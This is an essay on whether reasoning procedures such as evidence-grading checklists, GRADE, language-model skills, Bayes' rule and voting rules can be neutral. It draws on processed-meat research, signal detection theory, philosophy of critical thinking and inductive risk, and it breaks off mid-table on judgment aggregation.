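# Can a reasoning procedure be neutral? Checklists, structured methods and the conclusions they favour

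## What it would mean for a reasoning procedure to be neutral

A reasoning procedure is a fixed set of steps or rules for getting from evidence to a verdict. Medical reviewers follow one when they grade studies, intelligence analysts have several for ranking rival explanations of an event, and teachers give students checklists for judging a news story. The usual argument for such procedures is that people left to their own judgement make familiar mistakes, such as looking for evidence that suits them and stopping when they find it, and that steps fixed in advance leave less room for this. Recently, people have also begun writing such steps into the instructions of language models, the text-producing systems behind Claude and ChatGPT. A written procedure looks impartial because the people who wrote it usually had no particular answer in mind, but its steps may still favour some answers.

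### A checklist and a claim about processed meat

The claim that eating processed meat causes colorectal cancer can be assessed with a checklist such as *Scientific Critical Thinking*, a freely downloadable file of instructions that the company K-Dense wrote for Claude. Much of it is sensible advice about bias and statistics. It also contains a routine for grading evidence, which begins with the type of study. Randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at "high", while observational studies, in which researchers only record what people do anyway, start at "low". The grade then goes down for faults such as imprecision, and up for a large effect or for harm that grows with the dose.

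The evidence on processed meat and cancer is mainly observational, so the claim starts at "low". WHO's Q&A page *Cancer* (2015) reports that risk generally rose with the amount eaten in the studies that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) reviewed, and that pattern may raise the rating one level. But each 50 grams eaten daily was associated with only about an 18% increase in the risk of colorectal cancer, which few graders would call a large effect. Someone who follows the routine faithfully will probably rate the claim "low" or "moderate" and report that it isn't firmly established.

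Expert panels have disagreed on this. In 2015, IARC's working group of 22 experts from ten countries concluded that there was sufficient evidence that processed meat causes colorectal cancer. The 2019 guideline *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption*, from a 14-member panel of the NutriRECS consortium, suggested that adults continue eating processed meat as before. The panel called its recommendation weak and the evidence low-certainty. It used GRADE, the medical grading system from which K-Dense took its routine.

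The comparison is imperfect because IARC was grading how strong the evidence is that processed meat causes cancer at all, while NutriRECS was giving advice and weighed how much people value eating meat as well as its effects on them. Still, the dispute that followed had little to do with the numbers. Cancer organisations rejected the new advice, and Nigel Brockton of the American Institute for Cancer Research, quoted in the Science Focus article *Controversial new guidelines suggest there is no need to cut red meat*, argued that the panel's own results fitted the old advice to avoid processed meat. Brockton was a party to the dispute, but his argument is telling because it uses the panel's results to challenge its advice.

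A different grading rule helps to explain the cancer organisations' confidence. The World Cancer Research Fund judges diet by a method modelled on the Bradford Hill criteria, a list of considerations for inferring causes from observational data, as Wingrove, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using the Hierarchies of Evidence Applied to Lifestyle Medicine (HEALM) Approach*. *Benefits and Risks Associated with Meat Consumption during Key Life Processes*, a review, reports that the evidence against processed meat is "convincing" by that method. But K-Dense's file lists most of those considerations too. It includes biological plausibility, strength of association, cause preceding effect, and agreement between studies of different kinds just below the grading routine. The file gives no rule for weighing them against the starting grade, so a model following it could reach either verdict,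 depending on which part it treats as the rule and which as commentary.

### How a checklist reaches a language model

A scaffold is a reasoning procedure that someone imposes on a language model through its instructions. The simplest kind is a few lines in a prompt telling the model to list the hypotheses, consider the opposite and score each item. K-Dense's file belongs to a newer kind, the skill. In Agent Skills, an open format originally from Anthropic, a skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which has a name, a description and instructions for some task. Other companies adopted the format quickly. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in December that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation of its coding agent, Codex.

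At start-up, the agent has only each skill's name and description, which Anthropic estimates at about 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions into its context, the text it works from, and follows them. The description of K-Dense's skill covers evaluating scientific claims and the quality of evidence. If somebody has installed that skill, an ordinary question about ham could load the whole grading routine, which the person asking might never have read.

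Much of what people package in this way began as advice for human beings. The method in Anthropic's *How to use the Scientific Problem Selection Skill with Claude* comes from a 2024 paper on how scientists should choose their problems. In *LLM SATs FTW*, Roberts (2025), a cybersecurity instructor, describes small programs he built to run structured analytic techniques, the step-by-step methods that intelligence agencies teach analysts to reduce bias. One of them, analysis of competing hypotheses, ranks explanations by how much evidence is inconsistent with each. Roberts's program calls a model once to list the explanations, again to list evidence for and against each, and again to score them. A person then reviews the resulting table. Roberts tested it on the question of who planted the XZ backdoor, malicious code hidden in a widely used piece of software.

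*SATs for LLM Agentic Systems*, a page of ready-made prompts that draws on Roberts's work, argues for keeping the calls separate because a model that lists and judges explanations in one go tends to anchor on the first one it wrote. The page also concedes that nobody has formally measured how much bias such prompts remove. *Claude Code Thinking Skills*, a set of 28 frameworks, reports that in its developers' own tests, no skill has shown a robust, replicated gain in accuracy. *The evidence model*, from the 38-framework library Thinking Framework Skills, says that almost none of the research behind the library's methods tested an AI agent using them.

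Developers have packaged these procedures for use much faster than they have tested them. The developers of the 28 frameworks tried to measure accuracy, which differs from neutrality because a checklist can change which errors people make without changing how many they make.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who call a procedure neutral may mean any of three things, and a procedure can be neutral in one sense without being neutral in the others.

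The most exact meaning of neutrality is symmetry. A procedure is symmetrical if swapping the two sides of a question, along with their evidence, swaps the verdict and changes nothing else. If cohort studies, which follow large groups of people for years, had linked processed meat to less cancer instead of more, a reviewer using GRADE would still have started that evidence at "low". GRADE is therefore symmetrical between the claim that processed meat is harmful and the claim that it is protective.

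The problem arises when the two sides are "change your diet" and "carry on as you are". Low-certainty evidence supports neither very strongly, but people still have to eat something, and the NutriRECS panel suggested that they carry on. That suggestion was partly a default, the verdict a procedure gives when the evidence is missing or tied, though the panel had other reasons as well. A default favours one side in such cases, so a swap test, which runs a procedure on a question and on its mirror image, can come out differently depending on which mirror image the tester picks.

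In a looser sense, a procedure is neutral if it doesn't change the threshold, which is how strong the case for a claim must be before the judge accepts it. Complaints that a checklist is "biased towards doubt" are usually about this threshold. K-Dense's steps for evaluating a claim end with six red flags, among them causal language based on correlations, talk of proof, and extrapolation beyond the data. All six are signs that a claim is too strong. The list has no flags for judging a claim too harshly, although elsewhere the file warns against rejecting imperfect solutions and against reading a non-significant result as "no effect". A model working down that list may well reject more claims than before. Those rejections might be correct, but reading the list isn't enough to tell.

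Neutrality can also mean acceptability, where people who disagree about the answer are all willing to be bound by the procedure. A similar consideration influenced the choice of grading system by Britain's Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition. *Updating the Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition's Framework* reports that the committee's subgroup looked at four systems, dropped two because they required detailed evaluation of individual studies, and chose GRADE because it was the most recognised and widely used. That is a good reason for a committee that wants others to be able to compare its reports with theirs, but it isn't evidence that GRADE treats both sides of a dietary question alike. The cancer organisations, which were on one side of such a question, did not accept the conclusions reached using GRADE in 2019.

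A procedure can be symmetrical and acceptable to both sides but still be useless for finding out what is true. A coin toss is perfectly symmetrical, and two people who cannot agree will often accept it, but it cannot help them find out whether ham causes cancer.

People adopt reasoning procedures because their judgement goes wrong, and their errors lean in a particular direction. Suppose someone believes every headline about a new cancer cure, and nine in ten of those headlines are false. A procedure that works will change most of this person's verdicts from yes to no and none from no to yes. An observer who counted only these changes might well call the procedure biased towards rejection, but no procedure could correct this person without pushing in that direction. Steering is a reliable shift of verdicts towards one side that the evidence does not warrant. Establishing that a procedure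 steers therefore requires knowing something about which claims were true, as well as how the verdicts moved.

### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, a mathematical framework that psychologists developed to study perception, distinguishes two things that a change in verdicts can mean. Researchers now also apply it to misinformation, as in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*.

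True claims tend to look stronger to a judge than false ones, but the two groups overlap, much as the heights of men and women do. Discrimination is the distance between the groups, meaning how well the judge tells true claims from false ones, whatever share of claims the judge accepts. The threshold is the strength above which the judge accepts a claim. Lowering it leads the judge to reject fewer true claims but accept more false ones, and raising it does the opposite. The judge can make fewer mistakes of both kinds only by discriminating better.

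Two rates are enough to estimate the distance and the line. The hit rate H is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false claims that the judge accepts. The standard formulas, as they appear in *Flowers in the Attic*, a study of people looking for faces and flowers in visual noise, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, larger shares give positive numbers and smaller shares give negative ones. A d′ of 0 means the judge is guessing, and higher values mean better discrimination. The judge leans towards accepting when c is negative, towards rejecting when it is positive, and neither way when it is 0.

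Suppose a judge looks at 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and without help accepts 80 of the true and 30 of the false. Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, d′ is 0.842 + 0.524, or about 1.37, and c is −(0.842 − 0.524)/2, or about −0.16. The judge tells true claims from false ones fairly well, with a slight lean towards accepting them. The same judge then tries two checklists.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Wrong verdicts (of 200) | d′ | c |
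|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 80 | 30 | 50 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Checklist A | 87 | 20 | 33 | 1.97 | −0.14 |
| Checklist B | 60 | 13 | 53 | 1.38 | +0.44 |

Checklist A makes the judge better at telling true claims from false ones. The judge accepts more of the true claims and fewer of the false, d′ rises by 0.6, and c hardly changes. Checklist B only makes the judge reject more claims. Its d′ is practically the same as before, and the judge rejects 17 more false claims but also 20 more true ones. Anyone who tried the two checklists on false claims alone would prefer B, because the judge accepts 13 false claims with B and 20 with A. A known-answer test, which runs a procedure on questions whose right answers are known, therefore needs a balance of true and false claims.

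Real data can show the same pattern as Checklist B. Participants in *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* correctly identified 79.2% of the false news items but only 47.2% of the true ones, with a d′ of 0.33. These figures are rough because each person judged only six items. The study counts false news as the signal, so its negative c (−0.23) means a lean towards calling items false, the reverse of the convention in the table above.

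Checklist B's strictness can be justified if believing a falsehood does more damage than missing a truth. On these numbers, B does better than the unaided judge once a false acceptance is about 1.2 times as harmful as a false rejection, and better than even A once it is nearly four times as harmful. How much worse one error is than the other is a judgement, and whoever wrote the checklist made it, knowingly or not, for everyone who uses it.

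A shift in c can also be a correction. A very credulous judge, with the same d′ of 1.37, might accept 95 of the true claims and 61 of the false, which puts c at −0.96. A procedure that brings this judge's c to 0 changes those counts to roughly 75 and 25. The judge now rejects 56 more claims and makes 50 errors instead of 66, although discrimination has not improved. If a neutral procedure could never shift the threshold, this one would count as biased, which seems wrong.

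### A standard for one side, and a standard for all

Everything so far assumes that the judge holds every claim to the same standard, but people often don't. The best-known description of this fault is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). An isolated demand for rigor applies a sound standard to only one side. Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief in the Old West. Heraclitus tells the ranchers that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow he is leading away is not the cow they bought. Yet when he deposits the proceeds at the bank, he expects the banker to recognise him next time, so he applies his standard to the ranchers' property but not to his own.

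Alexander's other example is closer to real disputes about evidence. Economists tell a Science Czar they have found, at the usual level of statistical significance (p < 0.05), that a minimum wage helps the economy. The Czar asks for p < 0.01. When they meet that standard, the Czar objects that the study is only correlational. They then run a randomised trial in which every country splits itself in half for ten years, and the Czar worries about unpublished results. Each of these demands is reasonable, as he acknowledges. But when another team presents a study of six restaurants in Ohio with a non-significant trend in the opposite direction, the Czar accepts this as settling the question.

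Only the last ruling reveals the Czar's bias. Even a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the first three on their own, because the fault is that the Czar treats the two sides differently. In the terms above, this is a failure of symmetry. Slate Star Codex therefore proposes checking for consistency, by asking whether the person applies the same argument to everything else. The statistician Cosma Shalizi passes this test because, by Alexander's account, he finds everything in the world insufficiently rigorous, and Alexander has no quarrel with him.

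K-Dense has an explicit rule against the Czar's fault: "Don't apply stricter standards to findings you dislike". A model that followed this rule perfectly could still burden one side of a question much more than the other, because the same standard can be harder for one side to meet. For example, Wingrove and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether people's overall diet affects how long they live. They would have included randomised trials, but they found only 78 cohort studies, as they had expected, since hardly anyone will stick to an assigned diet for decades. Under GRADE, all of that evidence starts at "low", as does the evidence for any other slow effect of the way people live, whether helpful or harmful. Evidence for a claim about a pill can start at "high".

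The evidence may deserve that kind of burden. People who eat a lot of ham differ in other ways from people who don't, and in a cohort study those differences can look like an effect of the ham. None of the 78 studies had a low risk of bias. Even when Wingrove and colleagues regraded the evidence with HEALM, a more lenient system designed for questions that trials cannot settle, they rated it moderate at best and insufficient in some analyses.

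Reviewers can also mark evidence down too far. *Improving the trustworthiness of findings from nutrition evidence syntheses* describes how people using GRADE sometimes mark cohort studies down for confounding (the ham-eaters' other habits) when the low starting grade already allowed for it. A defender of GRADE can reasonably say that the evidence deserves the low starting grade. But the second deduction counts the same weakness twice, and that extra shift is steering, even if the reviewers would treat every cohort study the same way.

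## The case that sound procedures are neutral

Defenders of reasoning procedures can accept the complaint about GRADE's second deduction. Reviewers who mark a cohort study down twice for one weakness have applied the rule badly, and the remedy is to apply it properly. On this view, a sound procedure favours only the side with the better evidence. A procedure that favours a side for any other reason has a flaw, which people can find and repair by reasoning about it. The defenders' best examples are formal rules, because mathematicians can prove such rules neutral.

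### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that gives the amount by which new evidence should change someone's confidence. For two rival hypotheses, A and B, its simplest form is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if B is true.

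Suppose box A holds 80 red balls and 20 white ones, while box B holds 20 red and 80 white. Someone tosses a coin to choose a box and draws a red ball from it. The prior odds are even and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 0.8. If the two boxes swap labels, the ratio becomes 1/4 and A's probability becomes 0.2, so the box with more red balls gets 0.8 under either labelling.

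Bayes' rule treats both hypotheses alike even when the prior odds are lopsided. If the odds are 9 to 1 against A, the same red ball changes them to 9 to 4 against, which gives A a probability of about 0.31. If B had started at 9 to 1 against and the evidence had favoured it equally strongly, B would also have ended at about 0.31. But the rule doesn't limit how lopsided the prior odds can be. Somebody who starts at 999 to 1 against A and applies the rule correctly will still give A a probability of only 0.004 after seeing the red ball.

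### Neutrality as an axiom

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May made neutrality an exact axiom in a theorem about voting. Each voter compares two options, x and y, and contributes +1 for x, −1 for y or 0 for neither. A voting rule, f, turns these numbers into a result, which is again +1, −1 or 0 (a tie). The rule is neutral if reversing every vote reverses the result:

f(−d₁, …, −dₙ) = −f(d₁, …, dₙ)

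May added three more conditions. The rule must always give a result. It must be anonymous, meaning it makes no difference who cast which vote. And it must be responsive, so that if x is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards x, x wins. May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can affect the result. When those numbers are equal, reversing every vote leaves them unchanged, so the result must stay the same. Neutrality also requires the result to reverse when every vote does, so it must be a tie. From a tie, one more vote for x makes x win, and further votes for x cannot undo this. By neutrality, the same is true of y.

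Defenders take the theorem to show that a neutral rule can still reach verdicts and respond to every vote. The axiom also identifies rules that aren't neutral. Suppose a club changes its constitution only if two-thirds of its members agree. If 60 of its 100 members vote for a change and 40 vote against, the old constitution stays. If everyone's vote is reversed, it still stays. The rule fails the axiom because it makes the old constitution the default.

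May's theorem proves much less about reasoning than about voting. It deals with voters' preferences and doesn't assume that either option is correct, so it cannot show that majorities find the truth. Anonymity is also a bad principle for weighing evidence, though it is a good one for voters, because a trial with 10,000 patients should count for more than an anecdote. A checklist that gives every consideration one point and adds up the points works much like majority rule. It is neutral in May's sense, but it lets three weak reasons outweigh one excellent reason. Finally, the theorem takes two options as given and doesn't address how people ought to draw them up.

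### Arguing against rational standards

Neither Bayes' rule nor May's theorem can settle a dispute about which standard to apply, such as the one between the cancer organisations and the NutriRECS panel. Harvey Siegel of the University of Miami offers the best-known philosophical defence of neutral standards. He argues that people cannot reject rational standards without relying on them.

Harvey Siegel, in *Why Should Educators Care about Argumentation?*, applies the argument to the legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon, who rejected the norms of science as male criteria. Siegel argues that if MacKinnon wants no criteria at all, nobody has a reason to accept her rejection. If she wants different criteria, her preference for them is arbitrary unless some further criterion allows a fair comparison between the old set and the new.

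*Can Reasons for Rationality Be Redeemed?* (Siegel, 1996), a reply to the philosopher of education Hanan Alexander, makes a more general form of the argument. Alexander had imagined a determinist who believes that people's ideology decides what they count as a good reason. Siegel argues that if the determinist offers reasons for this belief, he has granted that reasons have force, and that without such reasons the belief is no challenge to anyone who thinks reasons have force.

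In *Rationality and Redemption*, Alexander (1996) objects that Siegel assumes what is at issue, namely that some reasons are independent of ideology. The determinist can answer "Who cares?" Alexander also quotes Robert Ennis, another theorist of critical thinking, who points out that Siegel's argument would at most show that the person asking for a justification is committed to rationality, not that rationality is justified. *Can Rationality Justify Itself?* (2003) argues that nobody can acquire this commitment by reasoning, because reasoning has force only for people who already have it.

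Siegel replies that Alexander confuses two meanings of "convince". An argument can give good support to its conclusion and still fail to move somebody who takes no interest in arguments. This is correct, and it answers the determinist who is unmoved, but not Ennis, whose objection isn't about persuasion. Even if everyone who argues has to assume that reasons count, that assumption could still lack a justification.

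This limitation matters less than it might seem in disputes about checklists, because everyone involved already accepts that reasons count. A bigger limitation is that the argument defends standards in general but no particular standard. Siegel says that particular standards can be defective, and credits feminist scholars with showing that some have been biased against women. People can therefore reject GRADE, or K-Dense's list of red flags, without rejecting standards altogether. They still need to explain what makes another procedure better, but they could do so with a known-answer test.

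Siegel wants to defend a stronger claim. Relativists hold that a reason is good only within some world view. Siegel (1985), in *Educating Reason*, answers that criteria for judging reasons can be "neutral, objective, and non-question-begging", while conceding that "the case must be made". His later examples of judgements that hold across cultures include arithmetic and the curvature of space. These are good examples of conclusions that are true for everyone, but they don't settle whether a method for reaching conclusions treats both sides of a question alike.

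### The charge that critical thinking is biased

Many critics accept that people need standards but object that the usual ones are slanted. Sharon Bailin, a philosopher of education at Simon Fraser University, addressed this complaint in "Is Critical Thinking Biased?" (1995). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* explains that anyone who takes a position is biased in the harmless sense of leaning one way, whereas the critics mean an unjustified preference for certain ways of knowing, often those of a dominant sex or culture. This distinction is close to the one between a shift in verdicts and steering.

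The encyclopedia lists many charges. Martin objects to preferring distance from a subject to closeness, and cites leading biologists and medical researchers who described an intimacy with what they studied. Barbara Thayer-Bacon objects that critical thinking puts reason above emotion and intuition, solitary thought above collaboration, and doubt above belief. Richard Paul complains that students who learn to analyse one argument at a time become good at finding fault with their opponents and more entrenched in their own prejudices.

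One reply is that these critics want to widen critical thinking, not abolish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes most of their proposals this way, and a wider form of critical thinking would still have standards. Some research has also found no difference between the sexes, Facione's on a test of critical thinking skills and Kuhn's in people's ability or willingness to engage in argument. But those results concern who is good at critical thinking, and the encyclopedia notes that Thayer-Bacon's charge of sexism never implied that women were worse at it.

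Bailin defends critical thinking without defending generic procedures. Emery Hyslop-Margison had attacked critical thinking for consisting of generic procedures detached from context, and Bailin (2003), in *The Virtue of Critical Thinking*, replies that the attack is misdirected. For Bailin, thinking critically means meeting the standards of good reasoning, and she and three colleagues had argued in 1999 that nobody can do so without knowing the concepts and principles of the subject. This may well answer Hyslop-Margison's objection to critical thinking, but it doesn't defend K-Dense's grading routine, which gives a study the same starting grade whether it is about ham or pills. That routine looks much more like what Hyslop-Margison attacked than what Bailin defends.

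Thayer-Bacon's charge about doubting and believing is the closest to the question of whether a procedure favours some conclusions. Even if a standard is indispensable, and women and men are equally good at applying it, it could still lead people to reject too many true claims. Philosophical argument can't rule that out; doing so requires a count of verdicts, like the one for Checklists A and B.

Other critics doubt that anyone can apply standards impartially. Hendricks (2004) sets out their case in *Critical Thinking and Transcendence*. Connie Missimer argues that one person judging alone cannot be impartial, since any argument looks reasonable to someone who has heard no other. Paul, Thayer-Bacon and Henry Giroux warn that people who think they have reached a neutral viewpoint will pass off a partial view as a universal one. Siegel, whom they often criticise, agrees that everyone judges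 from within some scheme of concepts, but he holds that people can still apply a standard to all claims alike while treating the standard itself as open to correction. Hendricks concludes that the two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests.

Siegel's modest version is easier to defend than a claim to perfect impartiality. But it depends on people noticing when a standard or its inputs are faulty, and some inputs are very easy to overlook.

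### Where equal chances come from

In the example of the two boxes, a coin toss fixed the prior odds. Most questions have no coin toss, so people who want to start out fair may give every possibility the same chance. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who named this the principle of indifference in 1921, showed that its answer can depend on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose a bag holds one ball, which is red, blue or green. Someone who divides the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a chance of 1/2, while someone who divides them into "red", "blue" and "green" gives it 1/3. Both have the same information, and both have treated every option on their list equally.

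Two people who apply Bayes' rule to the same evidence can reach different verdicts if they start with different probabilities. Suppose a witness who glimpsed the ball gives a report that is four times as likely if the ball is red as if it is blue or green. The person who started at 1/2 now gives red a probability of 0.8, and the person who started at 1/3 gives it 0.67. If both accept claims at 0.75, only the first accepts that the ball is red.

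A checklist that begins with "list the hypotheses" can do this to a real question, and so can the analysis of competing hypotheses that Roberts automated, if the analyst treats every hypothesis on the list as equally likely at the start. Suppose three reviewers are assessing the link between processed meat and cancer. One lists two hypotheses, that the meat causes cancer and that it doesn't. A sceptical reviewer lists causation and three other explanations: other habits of people who eat processed meat, chance, and unpublished studies that found no link. A reviewer with a background in biochemistry lists three ways the meat might cause cancer (nitrites, iron compounds and cooking at high heat) and one alternative, that it doesn't. Assume for simplicity that only one item on each list can be true, and that each new finding is four times as likely if the meat causes cancer, by whatever route,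 as under any other explanation.

| How the reviewer divides the possibilities | Starting chance that meat is the cause | After one finding | After three independent findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, or not | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Cause, or one of three other explanations | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| One of three causal routes, or not the cause | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

After one finding, the sceptic thinks the odds are close to even and the biochemist is nearly sure. Keynes's remedy was to apply the principle of indifference only to options that can't be split into further options of the same kind. This works for the faces of a die but doesn't help much here, because blue can be split into navy and sky blue, and "the ham-eaters' other habits" can be split into smoking, drinking and as many others as the reviewer chooses to list.

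Defenders can fairly reply that Bayes' rule doesn't require equal chances, so the fault lies with the principle of indifference, not the rule. People who judge without any procedure also start from assumptions, and usually they can't say what those are. A good procedure makes them write their assumptions down. A colleague who sees the sceptic's 0.25 can then ask why chance deserves as much weight as causation, and what people already know about nitrites or smoking may well settle the question. Outsiders can also point out options that nobody thought to list. Bailin and Battersby's *Beyond the Boundaries* takes up a similar idea, that studying the perspectives of other cultures can improve people's own beliefs and practices.

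The table also partly supports the defenders. After three findings the reviewers' starting points hardly matter, because evidence that everyone reads in the same way gradually outweighs them. But the findings have to be independent, and many of those on diet are not. Confounding could distort all 78 of the cohort studies that Wingrove and colleagues reviewed in the same direction, and 78 studies that share a weakness provide much less evidence than 78 independent findings. The reviewers must also agree on the likelihood ratio. Someone who thinks that the ham-eaters' other habits would produce the same statistics just as often will set it at 1, and no number of such studies will bring that person's view closer to the others'.

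Exposure also works only on what people can see and bother to read. The sceptic's 0.25 is on the page, but a colleague could easily mistake the decision to count three rival explanations separately for thoroughness and miss that it has halved the starting chance. Someone who asks a language model about ham and gets only the word "low" may never see a list. Even when colleagues find the disputed input, they may have no neutral value to replace it with. If they all settled on 0.57, they would still have to decide whether that is enough to act on, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

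## The case that every procedure favours some conclusions

The three reviewers still had to decide how much confidence is enough, and so does anyone whose procedure ends in a verdict. Critics of neutrality point out that whoever designs a procedure also has to decide what happens when the evidence falls short, in what order people combine their judgements, and what counts as a good reason. Each of these choices helps one side in some disputes, including disputes the designer has never heard of.

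### Checklists that a claim must pass in full

Suppose a reviewer accepts a claim only if it passes all ten items on a checklist, and a true claim has a 0.9 probability of passing each item. If the items are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another, a true claim passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The reviewer therefore rejects about two-thirds of true claims, even though each item alone would reject only one in ten.

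Lists of warning signs work the same way. If each of K-Dense's six red flags wrongly applies to one sound claim in ten, independently of the others, 47% of sound claims will have at least one flag. A model that rejected every flagged claim would then reject nearly half of the sound ones.

Something similar happens in logic classes. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin warns that when students apply the standard list of fallacies mechanically, "all arguments turn out to be bad". For example, they call a term vague if it has any borderline cases, and dismiss the argument that contains it. Fogelin wants them to check whether the argument depends on the vagueness.

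A list of this kind favours whichever side doesn't have to pass it. When the claim that a food additive is harmful fails the list, the additive stays on sale, but when the claim that it is safe fails, the additive stays off the market. The advantage comes from the default, meaning what happens when a claim fails, so it exists even if the ten items are equally fair in both cases.

Defenders can reply that the fault lies in requiring ten out of ten, which is easy to change. Suppose that false claims pass each item half the time:

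| Items a claim must pass | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 35% | 0.1% |
| At least nine | 74% | 1.1% |
| At least eight | 93% | 5.5% |
| At least seven | 99% | 17% |

When true and false claims are equally common, requiring a claim to pass at least eight of the ten items produces the fewest errors. Real items also overlap. For example, a small study may fail on precision and replication for the same reason. This overlap makes requiring all ten less strict. If the items overlapped completely, true claims would pass all ten 90% of the time.

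This is a good reply to the objection that checklists are bound to reject too much, but the reviewer still has to choose how many of the ten criteria to require. On these figures, requiring all ten is better than requiring nine only if accepting a false claim is about 40 times as harmful as rejecting a true one. Few people who write "the claim must meet all of the following" have decided that accepting a false claim is that much worse.

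### How sure is sure enough

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C_fp the cost of accepting it if it is false (a false positive), and C_fn the cost of rejecting it if it is true (a false negative). Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Accepting is therefore the better choice when:

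p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally bad, the threshold for accepting a claim is 0.5. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, and if a false rejection is nine times as bad, it is 0.1. Reviewers who settled on a probability of 0.57 for processed meat should accept the claim at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.1 and reject it at 0.9, even though the evidence is the same.

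In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

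Other philosophers had pointed out that scientists' values influence which problems they study. Rudner thought this argument was weak, because opponents could say that choosing a problem comes before the scientific reasoning. Deciding that the evidence is sufficient, however, is part of the reasoning itself.

Three years later, Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the argument to conclude that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The hypothesis that the batch is free of virus doesn't specify whether a doctor will give it to children or a vet will give it to pet monkeys, and the doctor needs to be much surer than the vet. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey thought scientists should instead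 report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each apply their own threshold.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.95 is the right figure, and so has made another value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that Rudner's objection was weighty. He also conceded that his view required a satisfactory theory of probability and looked nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

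Still, Jeffrey's advice suits many checklists. If a procedure ends in "probability 0.57", the person who bears the consequences can choose the threshold, whereas a result of "not established" already has a threshold built in. The advice works if the probability itself doesn't depend on such choices.

### Borderline tumours

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that a reasoning procedure often isn't neutral. Scientists make decisions under uncertainty throughout a study, and each decision can make false positives more likely than false negatives, or the reverse. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then examined their livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on this study.

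Pathologists have read the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and got different results each time. The US Environmental Protection Agency commissioned the second reading, in 1980, and the paper industry asked for the third, in 1990. By then pathologists had new categories that were supposed to make such slides easier to classify, but the seven who did the third reading still disagreed and settled the diagnoses by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin as a result.

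Many disagreements of this sort concern borderline growths. A pathologist who by default calls each one harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who by default calls each one cancerous will make it look more dangerous than it is.

Suppose 50 rats receive a chemical and 50 do not. Two of the untreated rats and four of the treated rats have clear tumours, and six more treated rats have borderline growths. If the pathologist counts the borderline growths as harmless, the comparison is 4 against 2, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 68% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts). If the pathologist counts them as tumours, the comparison is 10 against 2, and the figure falls to about 3%. Someone given either probability cannot undo the pathologist's decision by choosing a different threshold.

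Douglas agrees that it often helps to hide from the pathologists which rats received the chemical, so that any leaning affects both groups alike. But in the dioxin study the two higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could recognise those animals, and most of the borderline growths were in those two groups. Another remedy is to report the result both ways, which in the invented example would show readers that the conclusion depends on six growths.

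Reporting both ways becomes harder as the number of choices grows. Scientists also had to decide whether the dioxin study showed that there was a safe dose. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours, but with only 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected one extra cancer per hundred rats. The result is consistent with a safe dose, but also with a small risk that would matter a great deal in a large human population. A bigger study could reduce both kinds of error, but at the time a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

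Philosophers still disagree about how widely this argument applies. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele accepts the critics' objections to Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) defend the argument against Brian MacGillivray, who thinks risk assessment can and should be free of values.

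Douglas has the better of Jeffrey on studies like this one, because the choices come before the number.

### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

May's theorem about majority rule covers a single question. Many verdicts depend on several connected ones, and List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show that majority rule can then contradict itself. In an example they take from legal scholars, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant broke it (Q). Three judges vote as follows:

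| | P: valid contract | Q: contract broken | P and Q: liable |
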